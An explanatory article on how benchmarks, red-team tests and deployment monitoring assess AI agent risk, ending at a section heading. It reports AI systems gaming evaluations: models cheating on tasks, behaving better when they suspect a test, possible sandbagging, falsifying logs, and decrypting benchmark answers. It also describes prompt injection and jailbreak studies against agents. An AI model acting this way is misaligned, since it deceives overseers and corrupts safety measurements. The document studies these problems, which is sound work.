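# What benchmarks, red-team tests and the observation of deployed AI agents can each reveal about risk

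## Models, agents and deployed systems: what is being evaluated

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained model, usually a large language model, acts repeatedly through software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and look things up. Before releasing a new model, a company usually assesses its risks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail. Both methods developed around models that took in and produced text. An agent also has tools, memory, permissions and users, and it can fail because of how these interact, even if the model alone would have passed. Researchers and companies disagree about how far evaluators should also assess the whole agent, and about how much they can learn by observing it in use.

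### The parts of an agent

A *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. It has no tools and retains nothing from one call to the next. To act, it needs a loop. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as one in which the model receives the current state and selects an action, something carries the action out, and the model receives the result and selects again. The *harness* is the software that runs the loop. It executes the model's tool calls and determines how much of the earlier exchange the model receives each time. Model and harness together make an *agent*. A *deployed system* is an agent in use, together with its permissions, data, safeguards and users and the services it interacts with.

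Writers use these terms differently, and "system" causes the most confusion. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), an AI system is a model, perhaps with extra training and filters. In *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), "system" means the technical infrastructure around an agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) includes the human operators and their organisation in the deployed system. A company that says it has "tested the system" could therefore mean any of these.

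A hypothetical online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and may refund up to 100 euros without approval. Larger refunds need an employee's approval. The agent can pay out money wrongly for at least four reasons.

The model may be at fault. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought 40 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The model has both the rule and the order date but approves the refund anyway. Anyone could test for this mistake by giving the same text to the model alone, without a payment tool.

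Sometimes the model reasons well from an incomplete record. Another customer has exchanged thirty emails with the shop, and the harness shortens the older ones to fit the thread within the model's input limit. The shortened version omits the refund the shop gave him in March. The claim looks open, so the model pays it again. It might well have refused if it had been given the full thread, so testers who used only complete threads would not find the fault.

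Permissions can fail in a different way. Suppose the payment service applies the limit of 100 euros to each payment, and a customer asks for 240. The agent sends 100, then 100, then 40. Each payment is within the limit, and no employee sees any of them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a sample test for a refund agent that checks, among other things, that the refund call is for 100 or less, and all three payments would pass that check.

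The deployed system also includes the staff. The employee who handles the larger refunds reads the agent's proposals and clicks to approve them. After some weeks of sound proposals, she stops opening the orders behind them and approves a bad one. The shop still has human oversight on paper, but Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence is not enough to infer oversight, because opaque and fast-changing agents erode the operator's understanding of what they are doing and shorten the time available to step in. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and stop using a good agent. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users. The shop's records would then show falling use but not the reason.

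Real cases are harder to attribute to one component. An email might contain a hidden instruction to pay a stranger's account, an attack called prompt injection. The harness passes the email to the model without marking it as untrusted, the model follows the instruction, and the permissions allow a payment to an account that has never bought anything. Fixing any one of the three might have stopped the theft, so which one an investigator calls the cause is partly a matter of convention. Richard and colleagues argue more generally that some behaviour arises only in the assembled system and is hard to attribute to any component.

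### Tests, traces and monitors

A benchmark for the refund agent might consist of 200 stored emails, each with the right decision attached, and the score would be the share of emails the agent decides correctly. The scorer has to choose what to check, and Anthropic distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

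A benchmark score may reflect both the model's ability and the design of the harness, a problem raised in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two harness settings used on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games: one keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condenses long exchanges. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested a later OpenAI model in two harnesses at the same reasoning setting. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7% in a minimal harness and 98.6% in one that used OpenAI's own features. A shop using either score still has to ask which harness is more like its own.

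Red-team testers choose their attacks as they go instead of working through a fixed list of tasks. A tester might spend a week writing emails designed to get money out of the refund agent, changing tactics when one fails. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) credits the method with finding failures that ordinary use may not reveal, but criticises it for being episodic, because a team finds a weakness in one version and nobody tests the next as hard. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model from attacks on the system around it, and asks red teams to look for weaknesses that arise only when components interact. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often ordinary customers will run into it.

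Both kinds of test depend on records, and so does any study of an agent in use. The basic record is the *trace*, an ordered account of every model call and tool call in one agent run. *Observability* is how far a system's records let someone reconstruct what it did and why. Evaluators need it in tests as much as in live products. Pilditch and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, use the term "observability envelope" for the range of things an evaluator can reliably see or infer from an evaluation. They examined one run in which an agent had to do a piece of machine-learning research and write it up. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or something like ten million words. Helper agents, to which the main agent had delegated work, produced 89% of the tokens. A complete trace of such a run exists,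 but it is too long for any reviewer to read in full.

Evaluators therefore need a *monitor*, which can be a rule, a model or a person that reads traces and flags suspect behaviour. A rule that flags any order with two refunds in one day would have caught the 240 euros. Rules like this need no judgement. *Human-on-the-Bridge* observes that a program can check whether a tool call the agent claims to have made appears in the trace. Whether a customer deserved the refund is harder to decide and needs a person or another model, either of which can be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues add that a judging model may overstate its confidence and that its errors can be hard to verify, so a badly chosen monitor may give evaluators more text to read without adding to what they know.

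### What is examined, and where

Evaluators choose what to examine, the model or the whole agent, and where to examine it, in a test or in use. All four combinations exist, but discussions of this subject often conflate the two choices, as if tests were only for models and observation only for agents.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) cites one example of testing models and one of observing their use. The AI Democracy Projects asked several models questions about the election and found high rates of wrong answers in most of them. Microsoft and OpenAI tracked hacking groups through the groups' use of language models.

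Several governments' AI institutes have run a joint exercise to test whole agents. The British institute, UK AISI, led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore's led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers cared more about method than about scores, because they had learned from earlier exercises that small changes in method can shift the results a great deal. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial of agents in use. It found that software developers took longer over their tasks with the agent tools of the time than without them, according to Chen, Rabanser and colleagues' summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*.

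| | In a test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Researchers ask models about an election and count the wrong answers | Developers track how hacking groups use their models |
| **Whole agent** | Government institutes set agents tasks that probe for fraud and data leaks | METR times software developers with and without agent tools |

METR assigned the tools at random, so a study of AI systems in use can still have experimental controls. Testing systems and observing them in use differ by degree, and a good experiment can have features of both.

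Moving down the table, to test more of the system, does not by itself require moving to the right, to observe it in deployment. If benchmarks of the model miss the shortened email thread, the shop can test the whole agent before any customer writes in. That test could also find the split refund, if somebody thought to include a claim for 240 euros. Anthropic likewise advises that the agent in the test should work roughly as the agent in production does. A two-day trial would not have revealed the employee's habit of not reading, because the habit took weeks of real work to form and the trial would have shown her at her most careful.

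The case for observation therefore rests on failures that depend on conditions found only in actual use. These include habit, customer emails that no tester would have thought of, and accumulated memory. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains what it has learned is no longer the same a week later, even if nobody has announced a change.

### Where the argument came from

Safety engineers had this debate long before language models existed. In industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly constrained conditions, they assessed how each part could fail and added up the assessments to judge the whole. Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that this approach breaks down where software and people interact freely. Like the engineer Nancy Leveson, they call for analysing the system as a whole instead. They propose three layers of evaluation. *Capability*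 covers what the model and its technical components can produce. *Human interaction* covers what happens to the people who use it. *Systemic impact* covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, a much wider scope than evaluators of agents usually mean by "system-level".

Their example is misinformation. A tester can measure how often a model produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. Whether public knowledge suffers also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations known to them in October 2023, most tested capability and few covered the other two layers. They call capability tests critical, but criticize the field for doing little beyond them.

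The following year, Narayanan and Kapoor argued more bluntly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the context of its use. Take phishing, where a criminal emails people a link to a fraudulent page. The email itself may be an ordinary request to open a document before a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked page, which isn't part of the model's input, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places like email scanners. Because someone can always misuse a model, they argue, red teams should give early warning of what attackers can now do.

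Despite its broader title, the essay deals mainly with misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks such as prompt injection, which make up most of the risk to the shop. They also accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material of children, are wrong in any context. Agents complicate the premise because they have some of the missing context when they make a decision. An agent with a browser can open the linked page, which a text-only model cannot see, and the refund agent has the customer's order history. The harness supplies this context, which is a reason to examine more than the model.

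In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, so the appropriate level has to be worked out for each risk. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a similar split between professions. Traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for stated roads, speeds and weather, while frontier AI researchers typically study dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A shop can learn a great deal about how an agent handles its refunds, but it has no means of settling whether the underlying model could evade human control.

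### Three positions on observation

The mildest position is that observation is a useful supplement to tests. Anthropic recommends automated tests before launch, monitoring afterwards and regular human review of transcripts, because each method catches some problems the others miss. Tests can cover thousands of tasks without affecting customers, but they give false confidence if they do not match real usage. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) likewise treats evaluation as a continuing part of a changing system, with no final checkpoint.

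A stronger position is that evaluators should rely mainly on observation. Narayanan and Kapoor lend it some support, because they expect it to be far easier to spot misuse afterwards, from hundreds of queries by one account, than to build safety into the model. Their claim is about defences, though, and they note how little evidence developers had published on whether such monitoring works. Richard and colleagues reach a related conclusion from 240 documented testing practices. They find that the record is enough to support narrow claims about an agent before it is deployed, and that some of the evidence can only come from deployment, but they still want agents to be tested. To defend the stronger position, someone would have to show that even good tests of the whole agent would miss so much that most of the effort should go into observation.

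The sceptical view is that observation adds little where harm cannot be undone. It builds on a weakness that Anthropic lists, which is that monitoring is reactive and problems reach users before the company knows about them. This hardly matters with the split refund, where the shop loses 240 euros, notices, and changes the rule. But if the same agent sends a customer's home address to a man she is hiding from, a flag the next morning comes too late to help her, though it may protect other customers. How far the objection applies depends on when the monitor acts. A monitor that reads the log overnight is always too late, while one that holds each outgoing message until it has checked the trace can still prevent the harm, if it recognises the problem and the shop accepts the delay.

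## Controlled tests of the model alone

Testing a model before release can reveal risks before any customer is exposed to them. But the testers have to invent or collect the situations themselves, and what a result means depends on how they do it.

### How a benchmark produces a score

To run the refund benchmark on the model alone, a tester gives it one text containing everything it needs: the customer's email, the order record and the shop's rules. The model answers "refund" or "refuse". A program called the grader compares the answer with the stored decision and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average, so a model that decides 170 of the 200 emails correctly scores 85%. Other tasks need more elaborate grading. A coding benchmark runs software tests on the model's code, and a person or another model marks essays.

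A different 200 emails would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set. The *standard error* estimates how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. For answers marked 0 or 1, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.85 and n = 200, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 80% to 90%.

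The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 200 emails came from 50 customers who wrote four each, a model that misread one customer's order might get all four wrong, and the benchmark would contain less information than 200 unrelated emails. Miller's *clustered* standard error accounts for this. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large as the simple one.

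Suppose a second model gets 160 emails right, or 80%. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the five-point gap has a standard error of 3.8 points, and chance could easily explain it. But both models read the same emails, so Miller recommends comparing the models' results email by email, which removes the noise from emails that are easy or hard for both models. If they differ on 22 emails, with the first model right on 16 and the second on 6, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.3 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points, which excludes zero.

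Models also answer with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

If two models are tested with the same questions, instructions, settings and grader, a gap between their scores that is larger than the noise is evidence that one model is better at these questions. The stored emails would have to be a fair sample of what customers send for a score of 85% to imply that the shop will decide 15% of real claims wrongly.

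### How a red-team test produces an attack success rate

A red-team tester chooses something the model should not do, such as explaining how to build a phishing website, and tries to get the model to do it, perhaps by rewording the request or adding text designed to confuse the model. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a success.

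Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates usually give the share of objectives achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each objective. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They re-examined a study that reported a rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method was allowed 392 responses to each request, any one of which could count as a success, while the rival was allowed one.

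They also tried a very simple attack on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, sending each request unaltered 50 times at a setting that made the answers unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best specialised attack succeeded on 88%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of what looks like skill in an attack may be due to repeated attempts.

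Errors by the judge can also distort the measured rate. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the TPR is 90% and the FPR 30% for the first model, but 76% and 16% for the second, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

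None of this affects the simplest use of a red-team test, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One confirmed successful attack shows that the refund model can approve a false claim. It doesn't show how often the model will do so, because the tester, unlike customers, was searching for the failure.

### The case for testing before release

The shop can give next month's model the same 200 emails, and an outside researcher can repeat the test. Red-team exercises are harder to repeat. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that an attack success rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible. Testers can save the attacks that worked and run them again, but a new model may resist all of them and still be vulnerable to attacks nobody has tried.

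Testing the model alone also makes failures easier to explain. When a deployed agent pays a bad claim, an investigator has to consider the shortened email thread, the payment limit and the employee who approved the payment as possible causes. If the model approves the same claim with the full thread and the rule in front of it, the fault is in the model. The developer can then correct the model for every business that uses it, including those that would never have found the mistake.

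These tests matter most when the first failure could be a catastrophe. If a model can help someone with little training make a biological weapon, a company that relies on usage records to discover this might learn it from an attack, or from a user who had asked each question under an innocent pretext. If somebody stole the model and ran it elsewhere, the company would have no records of its use there.

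Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how tests can inform a release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new type. Anthropic ran some of the tests on a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals could hide what a model can do. It concluded that Opus 5 was below the higher threshold. It could not be fully confident whether the model had reached the lower one, so it assumed that it had and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters and security against theft of the model.

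Tests of cyber capability had a similar role. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding weaknesses in software, but well behind Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, at exploiting them. Anthropic released Opus 5 with safeguards that let users search for weaknesses in source code, which helps people defend their own software, but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Some of these tests gave the model tools, so they did not strictly test the model alone, but they were still meant to show what it could do for a skilled user. They don't measure how many people will try to misuse the model, but Anthropic can decide that a filter is worth having without that estimate.

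### Coverage and unrepresentative prompts

Testers can include only the situations they have thought of, and a failure that happens once in ten thousand emails probably won't appear in a test of 200. When UK AISI tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research, it found no attempts in the runs where nothing prompted the model to try. The institute cautioned that it had used a limited range of scenarios and had not tested for any other way the model could cause harm.

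The prompts in a test may also not represent what the test is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts that another team had written as examples of requests forbidden by AI companies' policies. In that team's results, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any attack. Part of this high rate came from models answering reasonable questions. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven to be borderline and two to be harmless.

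A confidence interval does not correct for this. It accounts for chance in which questions were drawn from a set of possible questions. If that set is the wrong one, adding more questions from it only makes the estimate more precise, not more relevant.

### Faulty tasks: the audit of SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks contain tasks that a good answer cannot pass. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the unfixed code, and has to produce a fix. The grader then runs two sets of software tests that the model cannot see. One set fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, and the other checks that the fix has not broken anything else. The fix has to pass every test in both sets. Companies ran the benchmark on models in harnesses but quoted the scores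 as a measure of the model.

To screen out bad tasks, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it settled on the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark), which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

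The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

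The figure of 59.4% is the share of bad tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not in the whole benchmark. Those 82 bad tasks are 16% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It audited hard tasks, where it was most likely to find faults. Such an audit is more likely to catch tests that reject correct code, since they make a task look hard. It would tend to miss tests that accept incorrect code, which make a task look easy.

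The audit also found that scores can be too high, because the problems and their solutions are public and models had been trained on some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact details of certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description did not mention. Those 31 tasks are worth six points on the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

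Strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out or to affect every model equally, so comparisons between models, the main purpose of a benchmark, become unreliable. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, though the term can also cover mentioning the test in written reasoning or behaving differently because of it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its behaviour.

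In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six models with publicly downloadable weights for signs that the models recognize when they are being tested. They recorded each model's internal activity when they told it in the prompt that it was talking to a real user, and again when they told it that it was talking to an evaluator. They used the difference to build a probe, which they then tried on new prompts. Given one benchmark question and one real conversation, the probe at its best layer told them apart more than 70% of the time in every model, where guessing would give 50%. The models seldom mentioned being tested. At most 6.1% of any model's responses contained even a weak sign of it, and the probe's reading for a prompt poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal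 that the probe measures in four of the models, those models talked about testing more. The researchers measured only what the models wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would also have acted differently.

According to Anthropic, UK AISI found a similar gap in Claude Opus 5. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs, but when UK AISI showed it real usage records beside synthetic copies and asked which were which, it was right 95% of the time. Telling them apart when asked is different from noticing a test unprompted, but a low rate of mentions is still weak evidence that a model mistook the test for real use.

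A model can also mention graders or oversight less often because it has learned to keep such reasoning out of its text. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test that tempts a model to falsify a log. A version of o3 from late in one stage of training reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. The released version reasoned about them in 2.7% of runs and misbehaved in 0.7%. The later training may have made the model more honest, or it may have taught the model to leave this reasoning out. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

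The best way to find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is to alter what the model believes and measure what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs with the ordinary prompt, but in only 7% when the prompt began with one extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

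The post calls its results very tentative, and this comparison comes from a single task. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave. Still, the effect is large enough to distort a comparison between models. On peralice's wider benchmark, made up mostly of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a badly designed grader, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. A buyer who relied on the trap benchmark would think Fable 5.2 was much more honest than Claude Opus 5.5.

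*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a different result for six models tested on how they respond to warnings and restrictions. Telling the agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the test's objective shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the named objective was correct. When the models guessed the objective themselves, they succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is only a correlation, but it is plausible, because a model looking for planted instructions may mistake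 a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

The two experiments may be compatible, since peralice's extra line contains a hint about what the benchmark measures as well as a notice that the model is being tested. If so, awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, depending on what it infers the evaluator wants.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The size of the effect evidently varies by model and test, so a developer cannot measure it once and apply the same correction to every model and test.

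Telling the model that a test scenario is real may not help much either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model built to study how models recognize tests without saying so. The model's output contains a marker that depends on whether it takes a scenario for a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, possibly because a company can also evaluate a deployed model.

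### Which results awareness undermines least

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort a measured rate of misbehaviour by choosing to behave differently. Ability is harder to fake, because a model that writes a program that breaks into a computer has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the situation. OpenAI's study of o3 gives this argument some support. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as intended. As training went on, explicit recognition of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs on such tests. It stayed at zero on capability tests, although broader reasoning about graders and rewards increased on both kinds of test.

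Recognizing a test can still inflate a model's capability score if it leads the model to the answers. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure information online, then found and decrypted the answers.

A low capability score may understate what a model can do, because the model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers this possible in its 2026 risk report. A model might do it to improve its chances of release or to reduce its monitoring.

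Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from Opus 5's tests of biological, cyber and AI research capability. A grading model marked 18 as at all concerning. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to score extra points and declined to use it because that would have been cheating. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that would have affected the results. But the check relied on what the transcripts contained, so it could miss a model that held back without writing anything about it. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability is therefore stronger than evidence that it lacks one.

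When a red team finds a working attack, the company has something definite to fix, even if the model suspected a test. Failing to find one is less reassuring, because a model that suspects it is being tested may refuse a request that it would grant to a customer.

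## Controlled tests of the whole agent

The shop can also test the complete agent before launch. It can set up a copy of the shop with invented customers, a duplicate order database and a payment service that moves no money, then send the agent the emails and check what it has done by the end. The results are harder to interpret than those from a test of the model, because the copy may differ from the real shop in important ways, and an agent that takes thirty steps may take different steps when the test is repeated.

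### The same model attacked alone and inside an agent

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on its own and then as part of a sales-analysis assistant for online shops. Of the assistant's six agents, one talked to the user, one managed report writing, and four analysed revenue, products, orders and strategy. Between them they could run code and search the web and a knowledge base. The researchers had the assistant answer four user messages, which took 29 calls to the model, and saved the model's input at each call. They refer to these calls as actions.

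The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote an attack for each request and revised it based on the response, for up to four rounds. GPT-4o-mini also scored the responses, and only those with the top score for harmfulness counted as successes. Against the model alone, the attacks succeeded on 15 of the 38 requests, or 39.5%. Nine of the 15 relied on role play and six on a claim of authority.

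The researchers then inserted those 15 successful prompts into the saved text of each action. Depending on the action, between 13% and 87% of them worked. The average success rate was 57% when the prompt appeared as a user message, 42% as a model message, and 40% as tool output.

Finally, they took 15 of the 23 requests for which the attack on the model alone had failed and tried them again at every action the agent took, this time for up to five rounds and with the attacking model able to read the agent's context. On average, the attacks succeeded on 46% of the requests at actions involving a tool call and on 37% at other actions. Wicaksono and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities are "agentic-only", meaning attackers can exploit them inside the agent but not in the model by itself.

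Part of this result could come from the number of attempts, as in the attack studies that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Each request got one series of four rounds on the model alone, but 29 series of five rounds, or up to 145 attempts, inside the agent. If the model refused a request four times on its own but granted it somewhere in the agent, that doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of weakness.

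The averages for single actions are better evidence, because each covers only five rounds. At a typical action, about two-fifths of the requests succeeded, although all of them had failed in four rounds on the model alone. These requests should therefore have been harder than the original 38, of which a similar share succeeded, so the agent's context probably weakened the model's refusals. To confirm this, the researchers would have needed to try the same 15 requests again on the model alone, with five rounds, but they report no such test.

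The reused prompts do not show that the agent is safer than the model. The researchers had selected prompts that had each worked once on the model, so the success rate there was 100% by construction, and some would probably have failed on a second try even on the model. When the researchers reinserted successful prompts from the agent attacks into exactly the same context, the prompts lost between 50% and 80% of their effectiveness. The 57% also can't be compared with the earlier 39.5%, because the 57% is a share of prompts that had already succeeded and the 39.5% is a share of all requests.

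Wicaksono and colleagues also rank the agent's tools by risk, with handovers between agents at the top. But the success rate was 67% for handovers to the strategy specialist and only 27% for handovers to the order specialist, below the 51% for running code. With 15 requests per action, one extra success changes a rate by almost seven percentage points, so developers should be wary of using this ranking to decide which tools to protect.

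The study tested one small model, set to a low level of reasoning, in one assistant. The same automated model wrote the attacks and judged them. The researchers judged what the tested model wrote at a single saved step, so the results do not show whether the six agents together would have carried out a harmful plan. But the attack success rate varied more between two steps of the same task than it does between many pairs of models, which is a good reason not to assume that a rate measured on a model also applies to an agent built on it.

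### Variation between runs and between set-ups

The shop's developers can change much of an agent without changing its model. Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much such choices affect an agent's results and how much the results vary by chance. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies (roughly, their distance) from images. For each task, the agent had a published specialist model and had to work out how to run it.

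The study varied five parts of the set-up: how much the agent was told about the task, whether the model wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps, how firmly the prompt instructed the agent to check its answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and the model's size. This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Each configuration ran five times on each task, for 8,640 runs, and further experiments brought the total to 18,240.

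On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own model, each run's score was the share of the gap that the agent closed. Among completed runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the rest came from differences between configurations. Among all completed runs, the share due to repetition was about 61%.

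A developer who tries two configurations once each could therefore easily pick the worse one. Averaging several runs helps because it divides the variance due to chance by the number of runs. With five runs per configuration, the variance due to chance falls from 54 parts to about 11, while the variance due to real differences stays at 46, so chance makes up about a fifth of the total.

Some tasks were much less predictable than others. On the galaxy task, 54% of completed runs failed to clearly beat a trivial answer, compared with 0.5% on a DNA task. On an RNA task, 72% of configurations finished in time in some of their five runs but not in others. An agent that faces each dangerous situation only once in a safety test may likewise pass by luck.

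Information about the task had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of model size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. The settings also interacted, so evaluators cannot safely test each one separately and add up the effects. More time helped the largest of the original models, but with the smaller two it raised the share of runs that finished and lowered their average score.

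The fourth task was a set of 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy, and the specialist was the weaker model. The agent's own model got 96.7% right when it answered directly, and the specialist got 67.1%. An agent could have scored about as well as its own model by ignoring the specialist, but agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Anyone who had tested only the agent's model would have expected the agents to get almost every question right.

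Wiedmann and colleagues also compared telling agents to check their work with giving them the means to check it. Agents compared their answers with some reference in 19% of runs when they had no instruction to check, and in only 22% under the strictest instruction, which was not to submit anything unless the check was convincing. In about three-quarters of runs, agents checked no more than the format of the answer.

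The researchers then added a tool that scored the agent's current answer against the correct solution. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled, partly because calls to the tool counted as checks. Scores rose on every task for both models they tried, though the runs took longer and cost more. No business has a tool that already contains the right answer, so the gain is closer to an upper limit on what a business could expect than to a forecast. In 4.4% of runs, agents used the tool to search for the answer by trial and error, but leaving those runs out barely changed the results.

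For the refund agent, the equivalent choice is between a prompt instruction to "make sure this customer has not already had a refund" and a tool that looks up past payments. Only a test of the whole agent can show whether it uses the tool.

### Reliability and the reading of traces

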